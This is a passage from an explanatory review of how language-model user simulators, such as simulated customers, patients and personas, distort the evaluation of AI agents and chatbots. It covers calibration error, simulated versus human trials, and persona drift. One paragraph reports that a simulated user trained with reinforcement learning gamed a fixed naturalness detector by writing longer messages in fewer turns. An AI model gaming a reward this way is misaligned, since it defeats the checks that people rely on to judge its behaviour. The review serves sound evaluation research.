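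In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent, ran all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark in training. In either case, scores obtained with different customer models are not comparable, because changing the customer model alone can shift an agent's score by about nine points.

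They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. Each person did four. They removed names and personality cues, such as being detail-oriented, from the instructions for both the people and the simulator.

With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points below its average with simulated customers on the same 18 tasks. That simulated average is 50% by design. Seshadri and colleagues had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The 67.8% figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45.2%.

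That average conceals larger gaps in both directions. To measure them, the researchers adapted a statistic called expected calibration error, which here serves as an outcome calibration error:

ECE = sum over difficulty levels of [share of human conversations at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|]

The measure would be zero if simulated and human success rates matched at every level. For the US participants, it was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderately hard tasks look easier.

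### Regression to the mean

Some of this pattern would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 0% level therefore probably includes tasks that are hard but not impossible, and new conversations with either people or the simulator would produce some successes. Similarly, new conversations at the 100% level would produce some failures. This is regression to the mean, and it occurs because the simulated success rates come from the same runs used to sort the tasks.

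To see how large the effect could be, suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Tasks with *k* successes in five runs then have an average true rate of (*k* + 1)/7, which is 14% at the 0% level, 57% at the 60% level and 86% at the 100% level. Comparing these rates with the nominal levels gives a calibration error of 8.6 points even if people and the simulator behave identically. With only three tasks per level, additional chance variation raises the expected error to about 11 points.

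On that assumption, regression to the mean could account for most of the 15.1 points. The effect would be smaller if the agent almost always or almost never completed most tasks. But Yao and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent completed about 61% of retail tasks on average, while its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%, so many tasks must fall between those extremes. The result at the 60% level, which is based on three tasks, is harder to explain this way because regression would lower it only to about 57%, not to 39%.

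The levels are unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks and told the simulator to be less polite, 11 tasks moved to a different level, although the overall success rate only fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. They interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt, but under the even-spread assumption, about 11 tasks would also move in a rerun with the same prompt. Using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and a separate set to compare with people would remove the problem.

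### Dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with about 40 people in most age groups. Regression to the mean cannot explain differences between the groups, because every group worked on tasks from the same set of 18.

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
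|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55+ | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of AAVE speakers. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at about 19 percentage points, but that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because dialect and race coincide in this sample, the study cannot show whether the gap was caused by the wording of the messages or by something else about the two groups. The differences between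 countries were not statistically significant.

The simulated average of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second. An evaluator who checked the simulator only against Standard American English speakers would have approved it and then overestimated how well the agent serves other customers.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated users, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of failures and the user for 40.0%. With people, the agent was responsible for 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. Much of the gap between people and simulated users therefore comes from participants who misunderstood or only partly followed their instructions. Real customers misunderstand things too, but they don't have to follow someone else's written shopping plan, so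 the agent might do better with them than with these participants.

### An index of realism

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task once, so the researchers could compare people with one another. They then had 31 language models play the customer.

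They summarise the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the plain average of six parts. Four parts describe behaviour. For each measure of behaviour, such as the percentage of polite messages, they compare the simulator's average *M* with the human average *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the similarity is 100 × 2 × 1.0/(29.0 + 1.0), or about 7. The fifth part is 100 × (1 − ECE), with ECE as a fraction. The sixth compares the survey ratings that simulated and human users gave the agent.

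| Part | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
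| Outcome calibration | Agent's success by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| **Index** | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0. People scored 92.7, less than a perfect score, because different batches of people also differ from each other. Of the 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, communication style contributes about 7 points, ratings nearly 4, and outcome calibration 0.6. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

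The index mostly compares averages, so a simulator could get full marks for politeness if every simulated customer were polite in 15% of messages, even though real customers range from curt to effusive. Its measure of reactions to errors counts words such as "frustrated" and "instead" anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

### Why the customers are too easy

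Compared with people, simulated customers give more details early, stay polite and cooperate after mistakes, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for agents. In one airline task, the agent confused two reservations. A human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while the customer simulated by GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to one of the two. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and it succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

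Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or users produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions rather than to greater realism. The models' low scores on the index fit that explanation.

Simulators can match people on outcome calibration and still be very unlike them overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same calibration error as people, 0.081, but ranks 28th of the 31 simulators on the overall index. GPT-4o's calibration error is slightly higher, at 0.096.

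One reason is that the database check discards most of the conversation. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The real person typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns, while the customer simulated by GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three. If the agent keeps asking until it has the information it needs, both conversations can end with the same return in the database.

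The measure is also too noisy to detect small gaps. Zhou and colleagues sort the 165 tasks into five difficulty groups by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so one simulator's lucky runs hardly affect the sorting. But each batch of people had only one conversation per task, or about 33 per group. Chance could make two batches differ by around eight points, which is roughly the human calibration error. A simulator whose error matches this figure may still be several points off.

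A low calibration error rules out a very large inflation of the success rate, because the error cannot be smaller than the gap in overall success. A simulator that yields 77.8% success must have an error of at least 0.14. The best-calibrated simulators are therefore not the ones that inflate the agent's success rate most, and an evaluator who needs only that rate has good reason to choose them, even over simulators that sound more human. Behavioural measures are still needed to find out whether customers will lose patience.

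Changing the simulator's instructions did not easily close the gap. Telling GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in the study lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, as some habits became more like theirs and others went too far.

### What the database check misses

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

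In some of these disagreements, the database check gives the better answer. A customer may be pleased with an exchange for the wrong lamp until it arrives, or with a refund that the policy forbids. But the check can be too strict, since an agent may solve the customer's problem in a valid way that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. It also gives the same score of 1 for completing a request and for correctly refusing one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a breach of policy if the agent makes the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

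If a company wants to know whether customers leave satisfied, even a perfect simulated customer would not make the database score the right measure. The score estimates a different quantity, and more realistic conversations would only make that estimate more accurate.

### Ranking assistants

Each study had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. A simulator reverses a ranking only if it favours some agents over others, as the flattering simulator favoured model A in the invented example.

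*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides more favourable evidence on rankings. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o also played the user in the same tasks, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants in these simulated conversations.

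They grouped the results by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 average ratings per task. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the simulated and human ratings. It is 1 when both produce the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With a basic simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. When the simulator also received a profile of the user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

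A profile describes traits such as message length, how the person gives feedback and what they already know. Profiles made the simulated maths students far less wordy. The basic simulator wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 24 for the best simulator with a profile and 16 for real people. More detail did not always help. For maths, a profile covering only how the person interacts worked better than a full one, perhaps because the model cannot keep to dozens of traits at once.

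The rater limits how high these correlations can go. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents, so a simulator that reaches 0.77 in maths is fairly close to that limit. The simulator costs about 9 cents per conversation, compared with $5.33 for a person.

The result calls for caution because the 27 ratings come from only nine assistants. Even if the ratings were independent, the uncertainty around 0.77 would run from roughly 0.55 to 0.89. In document creation, people rated all the assistants similarly except for two weak ones, which are easy to separate from the rest. The profiles also came from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce. A person who struggled with a poor assistant may get a profile that describes someone struggling, which would carry information about the assistant into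 the simulation. Researchers could rule this out by building each profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and testing it with another.

In coding, *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that four annotators who compared real with simulated users mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but simulated users who seem real to a reader may still lead to a different success rate than real users would. Conversely, some simulated customers in τ-bench are easy to tell from people but give roughly the same success rate as people do.

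### Models trained on people's messages

The general-purpose simulators above are all assistants prompted to play a user, and they were trained to be clear, thorough and agreeable. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small Llama model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, summarised what each user wanted, and trained the model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end a conversation, whereas assistants playing users rarely end one.

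UserLM-8B writes much more human-looking messages than GPT-4o does when playing a user. Its messages averaged 80 out of 100 for being human on a commercial detector of AI-written text, compared with 90 for real users and 3 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B also made conversations harder for the assistant. On 65 maths and coding tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant, the average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did.

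Naous and colleagues present the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but they had no human conversations on these tasks to compare it with. Part of the drop may come from the simulator's mistakes. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and even a good assistant will fail if it isn't given part of the question. UserLM-8B also often added demands of its own, such as a ban on Python's built-in min and max functions, though real users sometimes add demands too.

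General-purpose simulators tend to make the assistant look too good because they are clear and cooperative, while specially trained ones can make it look too bad because they leave things out. In the τ-bench comparison, most general-purpose simulators also produced success rates above the human figure, and the specially trained ones produced rates below it. An evaluator could run both kinds to get a rough range, although the true rate may fall outside it.

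Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to remove the trade-off. They took a model trained on real users' messages and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is rewarded for good ones. The reward combined how much of the task the simulated user conveyed, how natural its messages were and whether it stopped at the right time. They scored naturalness with a second model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They had to retrain this second model every 25 steps, because the simulator soon learned to score well against a fixed version by using longer messages and fewer turns.

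The result is called UserLM-2.0. A simulated conversation counts as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors such as copying the instruction, and passes at least one of three naturalness tests.

| User | Task conveyed (%) | Passes as natural (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, playing a user | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
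| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 improves on both sides of the trade-off, but its naturalness score depends on the test. On the strictest test, which uses a detector trained to recognise the specific simulator, it scored 9.4 out of 100, down from 25.3 before reinforcement learning. Real users scored 96.4. UserLM-2.0's overall pass rate is higher partly because a conversation passes if at least one detector classifies it as human.

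The model also performs poorly on complicated requests. It produced valid conversations for 91% of tasks with one sub-goal but only 13% of those with seven, whereas real users did so for 88% and 82%. Customer-service tasks often have several sub-goals. Gul and colleagues also trained and tested the model only on chatbot conversations, which involved no orders to look up or bookings to change.

Discarding the invalid conversations would introduce a distribution shift. An evaluator who started with equal numbers of single-goal and seven-goal conversations would keep about seven single-goal conversations for every seven-goal one. Reweighting would restore the balance between simple and complicated tasks, but the remaining complicated conversations would probably still be the ones that were easiest to explain.

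## Simulated patients compared with members of the public

A customer-service agent carries out the return or exchange itself, but a medical chatbot only gives advice, and the user decides what to do with it. An evaluation of the chatbot therefore has to predict the user's decision as well as the conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured those decisions in a randomised trial and then repeated the trial with a language model in place of the participants.

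### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario describes a patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including details irrelevant to the case. Participants imagined they were the patient, at home, and answered two questions.

The first question was which healthcare service they needed: an ambulance, accident and emergency, urgent primary care, a routine doctor's appointment or self-care. The three doctors had all agreed on the right choice. The second question asked for all the medical conditions relevant to that choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions they would consider. A response was correct if it named at least one condition from their combined lists.

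Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could each chat with a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from any one person. The researchers preregistered this human trial, publishing the plan in advance, and later added the tests without people to help explain the results.

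### The same scenarios measured four ways

Bean and colleagues tested the models alone by giving them the full text of each scenario with the questions. In the table, results involving a model are averages over the three models. The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the trial.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right care (%) |
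|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patient with a model | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People with a model | 34.5 or less | 44.2 or less |
| People without a model | 47 | about 43 |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at choosing care. An evaluator using the simulated patients would have concluded the opposite, because they scored about 14 points higher on both questions than the people without a chatbot. The simulation had no control group of its own, and adding one would not show how much the chatbot helps, because a simulated patient without a chatbot would still be GPT-4o, which can do most of the task alone.

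The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may overstate how much better the models' judgement was. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so listing more conditions raised the chance of a match, and people who had used a chatbot listed only 1.33 on average. The question about care allowed only one answer, so it does not have this problem.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether scores on medical exam questions predicted the human results. They took 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. For each of the 30 scenario-model pairs, they compared the model's exam score with the success rate of the people who used it. The exam score was higher in all 30 pairs for identifying conditions and in 26 for choosing care. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

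Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with human results. This finding is less certain than the first because some scores come from very few questions. Tinnitus had only six, for example, so chance alone could easily move its score by 15 points.

### Predicting people from simulated patients

For the simulated arm, GPT-4o played the patient in ten conversations for each of the 30 pairs, or 300 in all. Its instructions were to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use lay language, keep its messages short, and not invent symptoms. After talking to the model under test, it answered the same two questions as the participants.

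In 26 of the 30 pairs, the simulated patients chose the right care in all ten attempts or in none. Chance cannot explain this pattern, because ten successes in a row would be rare if the true rate were below 70%. Each scenario probably had effectively one patient, repeated ten times. In the human trial, each pair had about 60 responses from people who described their symptoms differently and drew different conclusions. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports a related problem with simulated psychiatric patients, who answer like an average patient instead of differing from one another as real people do. Common remedies reduce this problem but do not remove it.

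To see whether the scenarios that were hard for people were at least also hard in simulation, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model relating human success to simulated success, with one point for each of the ten scenarios. The regression coefficient is the slope of that line. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponds, on average, to a 10-point difference among people, while a slope of 0 would mean that simulated scores don't help predict human ones. The table gives the slopes with their 95% intervals.

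| Model | Right care | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For GPT-4o, the expected human success rate is 33 percentage points higher (interval 8 to 58) in a scenario where every simulated patient chose the right care than in one where none did. Overall success rates averaged about 57% in simulation and 43% among people, so a slope of 0.33 gives a predicted human success rate of about 57% when the simulated rate is 100%, and about 24% when it is zero. The interval for Llama 3 starts at zero and the one for Command R+ includes negative slopes, so for those two models the simulation may not help predict human success at all.

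Bean and colleagues call the simulated care scores "only weakly predictive". That is fair for estimating how many people will succeed, since all three intervals for care lie well below 1, but a little harsh for finding the hard scenarios. Simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, and human scores varied less, so even a perfect correlation would have given a slope well below 1. With ten scenarios per model, the published intervals imply correlations of roughly 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+. An evaluator could reasonably use such a simulation to decide which scenarios to test first with people. The simulated scores for naming conditions show no sign of being useful even for this, although ten scenarios are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

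### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations, one for each pair. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, and both mentioned a terrible headache and a stiff neck. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. In other conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail, or gave too much weight to a minor phrase such as "Saudi Arabia".

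Across all the human conversations, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, while each model alone did so in more than 90%. So in about a quarter of cases, the model didn't give the user a relevant condition that it would have named alone.

The drop between the conversations and people's final answers was even larger. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but at most 34.5% of people's final answers included one. So in at least a third of conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition and the person left it out. Choosing well was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. People's final lists were 38.7% correct, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

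The simulated patients probably reproduced some of the first loss but little of the second. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far below the models' 94.9% but fairly close to the 69% of human conversations in which the chatbot mentioned one. This is consistent with a simulated patient who describes the case briefly, receives incomplete advice and mostly repeats it. The size of each loss in simulation is uncertain because Bean and colleagues report how often the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition only for the human conversations. Even if the first loss was about the right size, the slopes near zero suggest that it occurred in the wrong scenarios.

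*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares newer models with people trained to play patients. Most of the models stayed closer to the clinician's words than the actors did, which is another reason to expect simulated patients to follow advice too readily.

### What conversation data can check

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses this trial to sort the assumptions behind a medical benchmark by the data needed to test them. Task assumptions are about the conversations, for example that users write as doctors do or put everything into one message. An evaluator can test them by comparing the benchmark with a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions can't be settled with transcripts, because they are about what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether people follow the advice and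 whether following it improves their health.

Raman and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions one at a time to divide up the fall in naming conditions:

| Condition | Success (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written scenario, model alone | 95 | |
| Patient-written request in a single message | 83 | 12 |
| Patient's conversation over several turns | 64 | 19 |
| Patient gives the final answer | 34 | 30 |

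Task assumptions account for 31 points and outcome assumptions for the other 30. The order in which the task assumptions are relaxed affects how the 31 points split into 12 and 19, but not their total. The simulated patients' 60.7% is close to the 64% that remains once the conversations are realistic, which again suggests that the simulation did not capture the user's decision.

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks can close only about half of the gap, and that the rest requires behavioural studies or randomised trials. However, the 30 points are based on what participants wrote about an imaginary illness a few minutes after the chat, not on anyone's health. A modest study could measure how often people adopt a chatbot's suggestions. A researcher could then build that rate into a simulated patient and test it on new scenarios.

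Health outcomes are much harder to obtain. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it cannot show whether naming the right condition leads to better care. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers viewed notes written with a model's help more favourably, but the help did not improve their decisions about which patients to test. A simulator that perfectly predicted the health workers' opinions would not have shown this lack of improvement.

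### Newer models and better simulated patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The three models are more than two years old and much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models could already do that alone. A model that asks where the pain is and when it started might recover much of the first loss, and one that clearly explains which of its suggestions is most likely might reduce the second.

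People can benefit from a model under other conditions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge the answer, so this result is weak evidence about the general public.

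No published study appears to have repeated all four measurements with newer models. The closest is a randomised trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Between April and July 2025, 6,360 people each read one of 48 scenarios, answered unaided, then answered again with a search engine, DeepSeek-v3 or DeepSeek-r1. The researchers also gave the scenarios to four models alone and to 33 doctors. The registry entry lists neither results nor a simulated-patient arm.

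*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for simulation. An agent trained in simulation did better than the untrained version of the same model, both in 127 scenarios with simulated patients and in a randomised, double-blind test with psychiatrists playing patients. Tests with simulated patients were therefore enough to identify the better of the two agents, which is often all a developer needs. But psychiatrists playing patients know which details matter and are unlikely to misunderstand the agent, so they differ from the public in the same ways that simulated patients do.

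*MTDiag* (2026) tries to make simulated patients more realistic by using UserLM-8B, the model trained on real users' messages, so that they write incomplete and colloquial descriptions. This addresses what people leave out, but not what they do with the advice. How real a simulated patient sounds is also a poor guide to how well it predicts people's decisions. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), people trying to tell GPT-4o's patients from real ones identified the simulated replies less often than they would have by chance. Yet simulated patients using the same model failed to predict the results of the 2024 trial.

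Developers still use the basic method with newer models. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. GPT-5.2 runs one of the tools, plays that tool's patient and acts as the automated judge, and there is a separate human evaluation of 40 cases. A simulated patient that shares the tool's medical knowledge and phrasing is unlikely to misread its advice the way a worried member of the public might.

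## Changing one trait of a simulated user

A stress test needs to change one part of the interaction and leave the rest alone. With a user simulator, researchers usually try to do this by changing a sentence in the prompt. For example, a researcher adds "you are impatient" to the simulated customer's instructions and treats the change in the agent's score as the effect of impatience. But the language model may also make an impatient customer ruder or worse informed, and the score then reflects all of these changes together. Something similar can happen when the researcher changes only the agent and leaves the persona (the short description that the simulator acts out) untouched.

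### Identical personas, different people

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two health-coaching chatbots. Each one talks to a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms and the other keeps to generalities. To keep the conversation coherent, the model simulating him may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the general one. If the general coach gets better ratings, it may be more helpful, or its simulated users may just be easier to please.

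This happens because language models learn mostly from records of what people did, not from experiments. In those records, athletes are more likely to seek out technical advice, so technical advice is a clue that the person is an athlete. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third factor, here fitness, is linked to both the condition someone meets and the outcome. A randomised trial with people avoids it because chance decides who meets which coach, so the choice of coach is unrelated to anyone's sporting history. But the model fills in a simulated user's history after seeing the condition, so that history can depend on the condition.

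In symbols, the two kinds of experiment average over different populations:

- With people: average outcome = sum over traits of [outcome with this coach, given the traits × P(traits | persona)]
- With simulated users: average outcome = sum over traits of [outcome with this coach, given the traits × P(traits | persona, coach)]

The observed difference between the coaches is then the true effect plus a selection bias, which Lin and colleagues attribute to "user drift". Suppose athletes are satisfied with either coach 50% of the time and casual exercisers 70% of the time, so the coaches are equally good. If the model plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and 20% with the general one, satisfaction is 54% for the technical coach and 66% for the general one. The whole 12-point difference is bias, and running more conversations would estimate it more precisely without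 removing it.

### Questions that the condition cannot affect

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the condition could not have changed in a real person. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. A conversation about exercise cannot change someone's race or citizenship, so the answers should have the same distribution with both coaches. Age would also work if the persona didn't already state it. But the control must depend on the hidden traits that matter. A question about blood type would probably show no difference even if every simulated user had become an athlete.

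They measure the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over answers of |share in one condition − share in the other|

If 60% of simulated users call themselves Democrats in one condition and 40% do in the other, and the rest call themselves Republicans, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The distance is 0 when the answers are distributed identically and 1 when the two conditions have no answers in common.

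Six models simulated the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. In a survey experiment, each persona had the age and sex of a real respondent. The simulated user read a statement stressing either border security or immigrants' contribution to the economy, then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. In two other experiments, the user asked an assistant for a book or a film. The assistant had instructions to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably, and the user then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers asked each control question in a separate copy of the conversation so no answer could influence another.

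Lin and colleagues found substantial drift across models and experiments. Drift in the survey was similar for most models but much larger for Gemma-3-4B. It varied widely with books and films, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little with films. The researchers suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring what kind of person would have a given conversation. That is plausible, but Gemma-3-4B drifted the most in the survey, and GPT-OSS-20B often declined to answer the control questions, which can hide drift.

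Part of any measured distance is noise. Five of the models ran each of 100 personas 30 times per condition. With 30 runs, a yes-or-no control with evenly split answers gives an average distance of about 0.10 even without drift. For Gemini 3 Flash, which ran ten personas five times each, the average is about 0.25. Averaging over personas does not remove this noise because distances are never negative. A second batch of conversations under the same condition would show how much distance to expect from chance.

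Some of the controls are also more likely than race to be affected by the condition itself. The survey experiment used political ideology and views on terrorism, which a real person might report a little differently after just reading about border security. In the book experiment, one control asked whether the user had heard of the book before. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may change answers to such closely related questions, while answers to demographic questions sometimes barely changed even though the estimated effect was still changing.

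### Writing more into the persona

The proposed remedy is to specify more of the simulated user's traits before the conversation starts. After running each condition, the researchers ask the simulated user for two more facts about itself. For each persona, they pick one pair of answers at random from the pooled runs of both conditions, add it to the persona and start again. They first ask about region, income, education, marital status and religion, then about the topic, such as whether the user works in an industry that employs many immigrants or reads reviews before choosing a book.

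In the survey, this reduced the distance between conditions. For several models, though, the distance first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when they added religion and the topic questions. This matters in practice because many simulated panels specify only general demographics. With books and films, the remedy clearly worked for Gemma-4-31B but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

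The estimated effect of the condition also changed during the early rounds and then levelled off, which is good evidence that drift had distorted it. But no people took part, so nobody knows the true effect or how much of the bias the remedy removed. An estimate can also level off at the wrong value. In the coaching example, fixing income, education and religion would leave most of the 12-point error if none of them determined whether the model played an athlete. The two groups would then wrongly appear to match on a control question unrelated to fitness.

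A longer persona has drawbacks too. Each added fact may narrow the population the experiment was meant to represent, and for Gemma-4-31B the overall mix of simulated respondents did change over the rounds. Models also fail to retain parts of the persona. When asked about it after the book conversations, Gemma-3-4B had retained by far the least.

### Generating less cooperative customers

Whereas Lin and colleagues try to keep the user the same, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, set out to vary the user while keeping the task the same. Their method, Persona Policies, adds a paragraph on how to communicate to the simulated customer's instructions in *τ²-Bench*. The customer's goal and private facts, and the test for success, are supposed to stay unchanged.

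A computer program writes these paragraphs, and a language model repeatedly rewrites the program. The researchers first gave the program four traits to switch on or off: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. For each version of the program, they ran conversations between its customers and an agent, then scored the customers on human-likeness and coverage. Human-likeness is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a person. Coverage measures how well a group of personas spans the range of real behaviour. Both use 19 features of the customer's messages, such as length, politeness, pushback and how early identifying details appear. The human examples come from conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues. The researchers kept the versions that scored well, and the language model rewrote them again.

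One resulting program varies five behaviours: splitting a thought over several messages, withholding information, typing in lower case with mistakes, ignoring parts of the agent's message, and showing stress. The table gives the scores for retail tasks with Qwen3-Next-80B as the customer.

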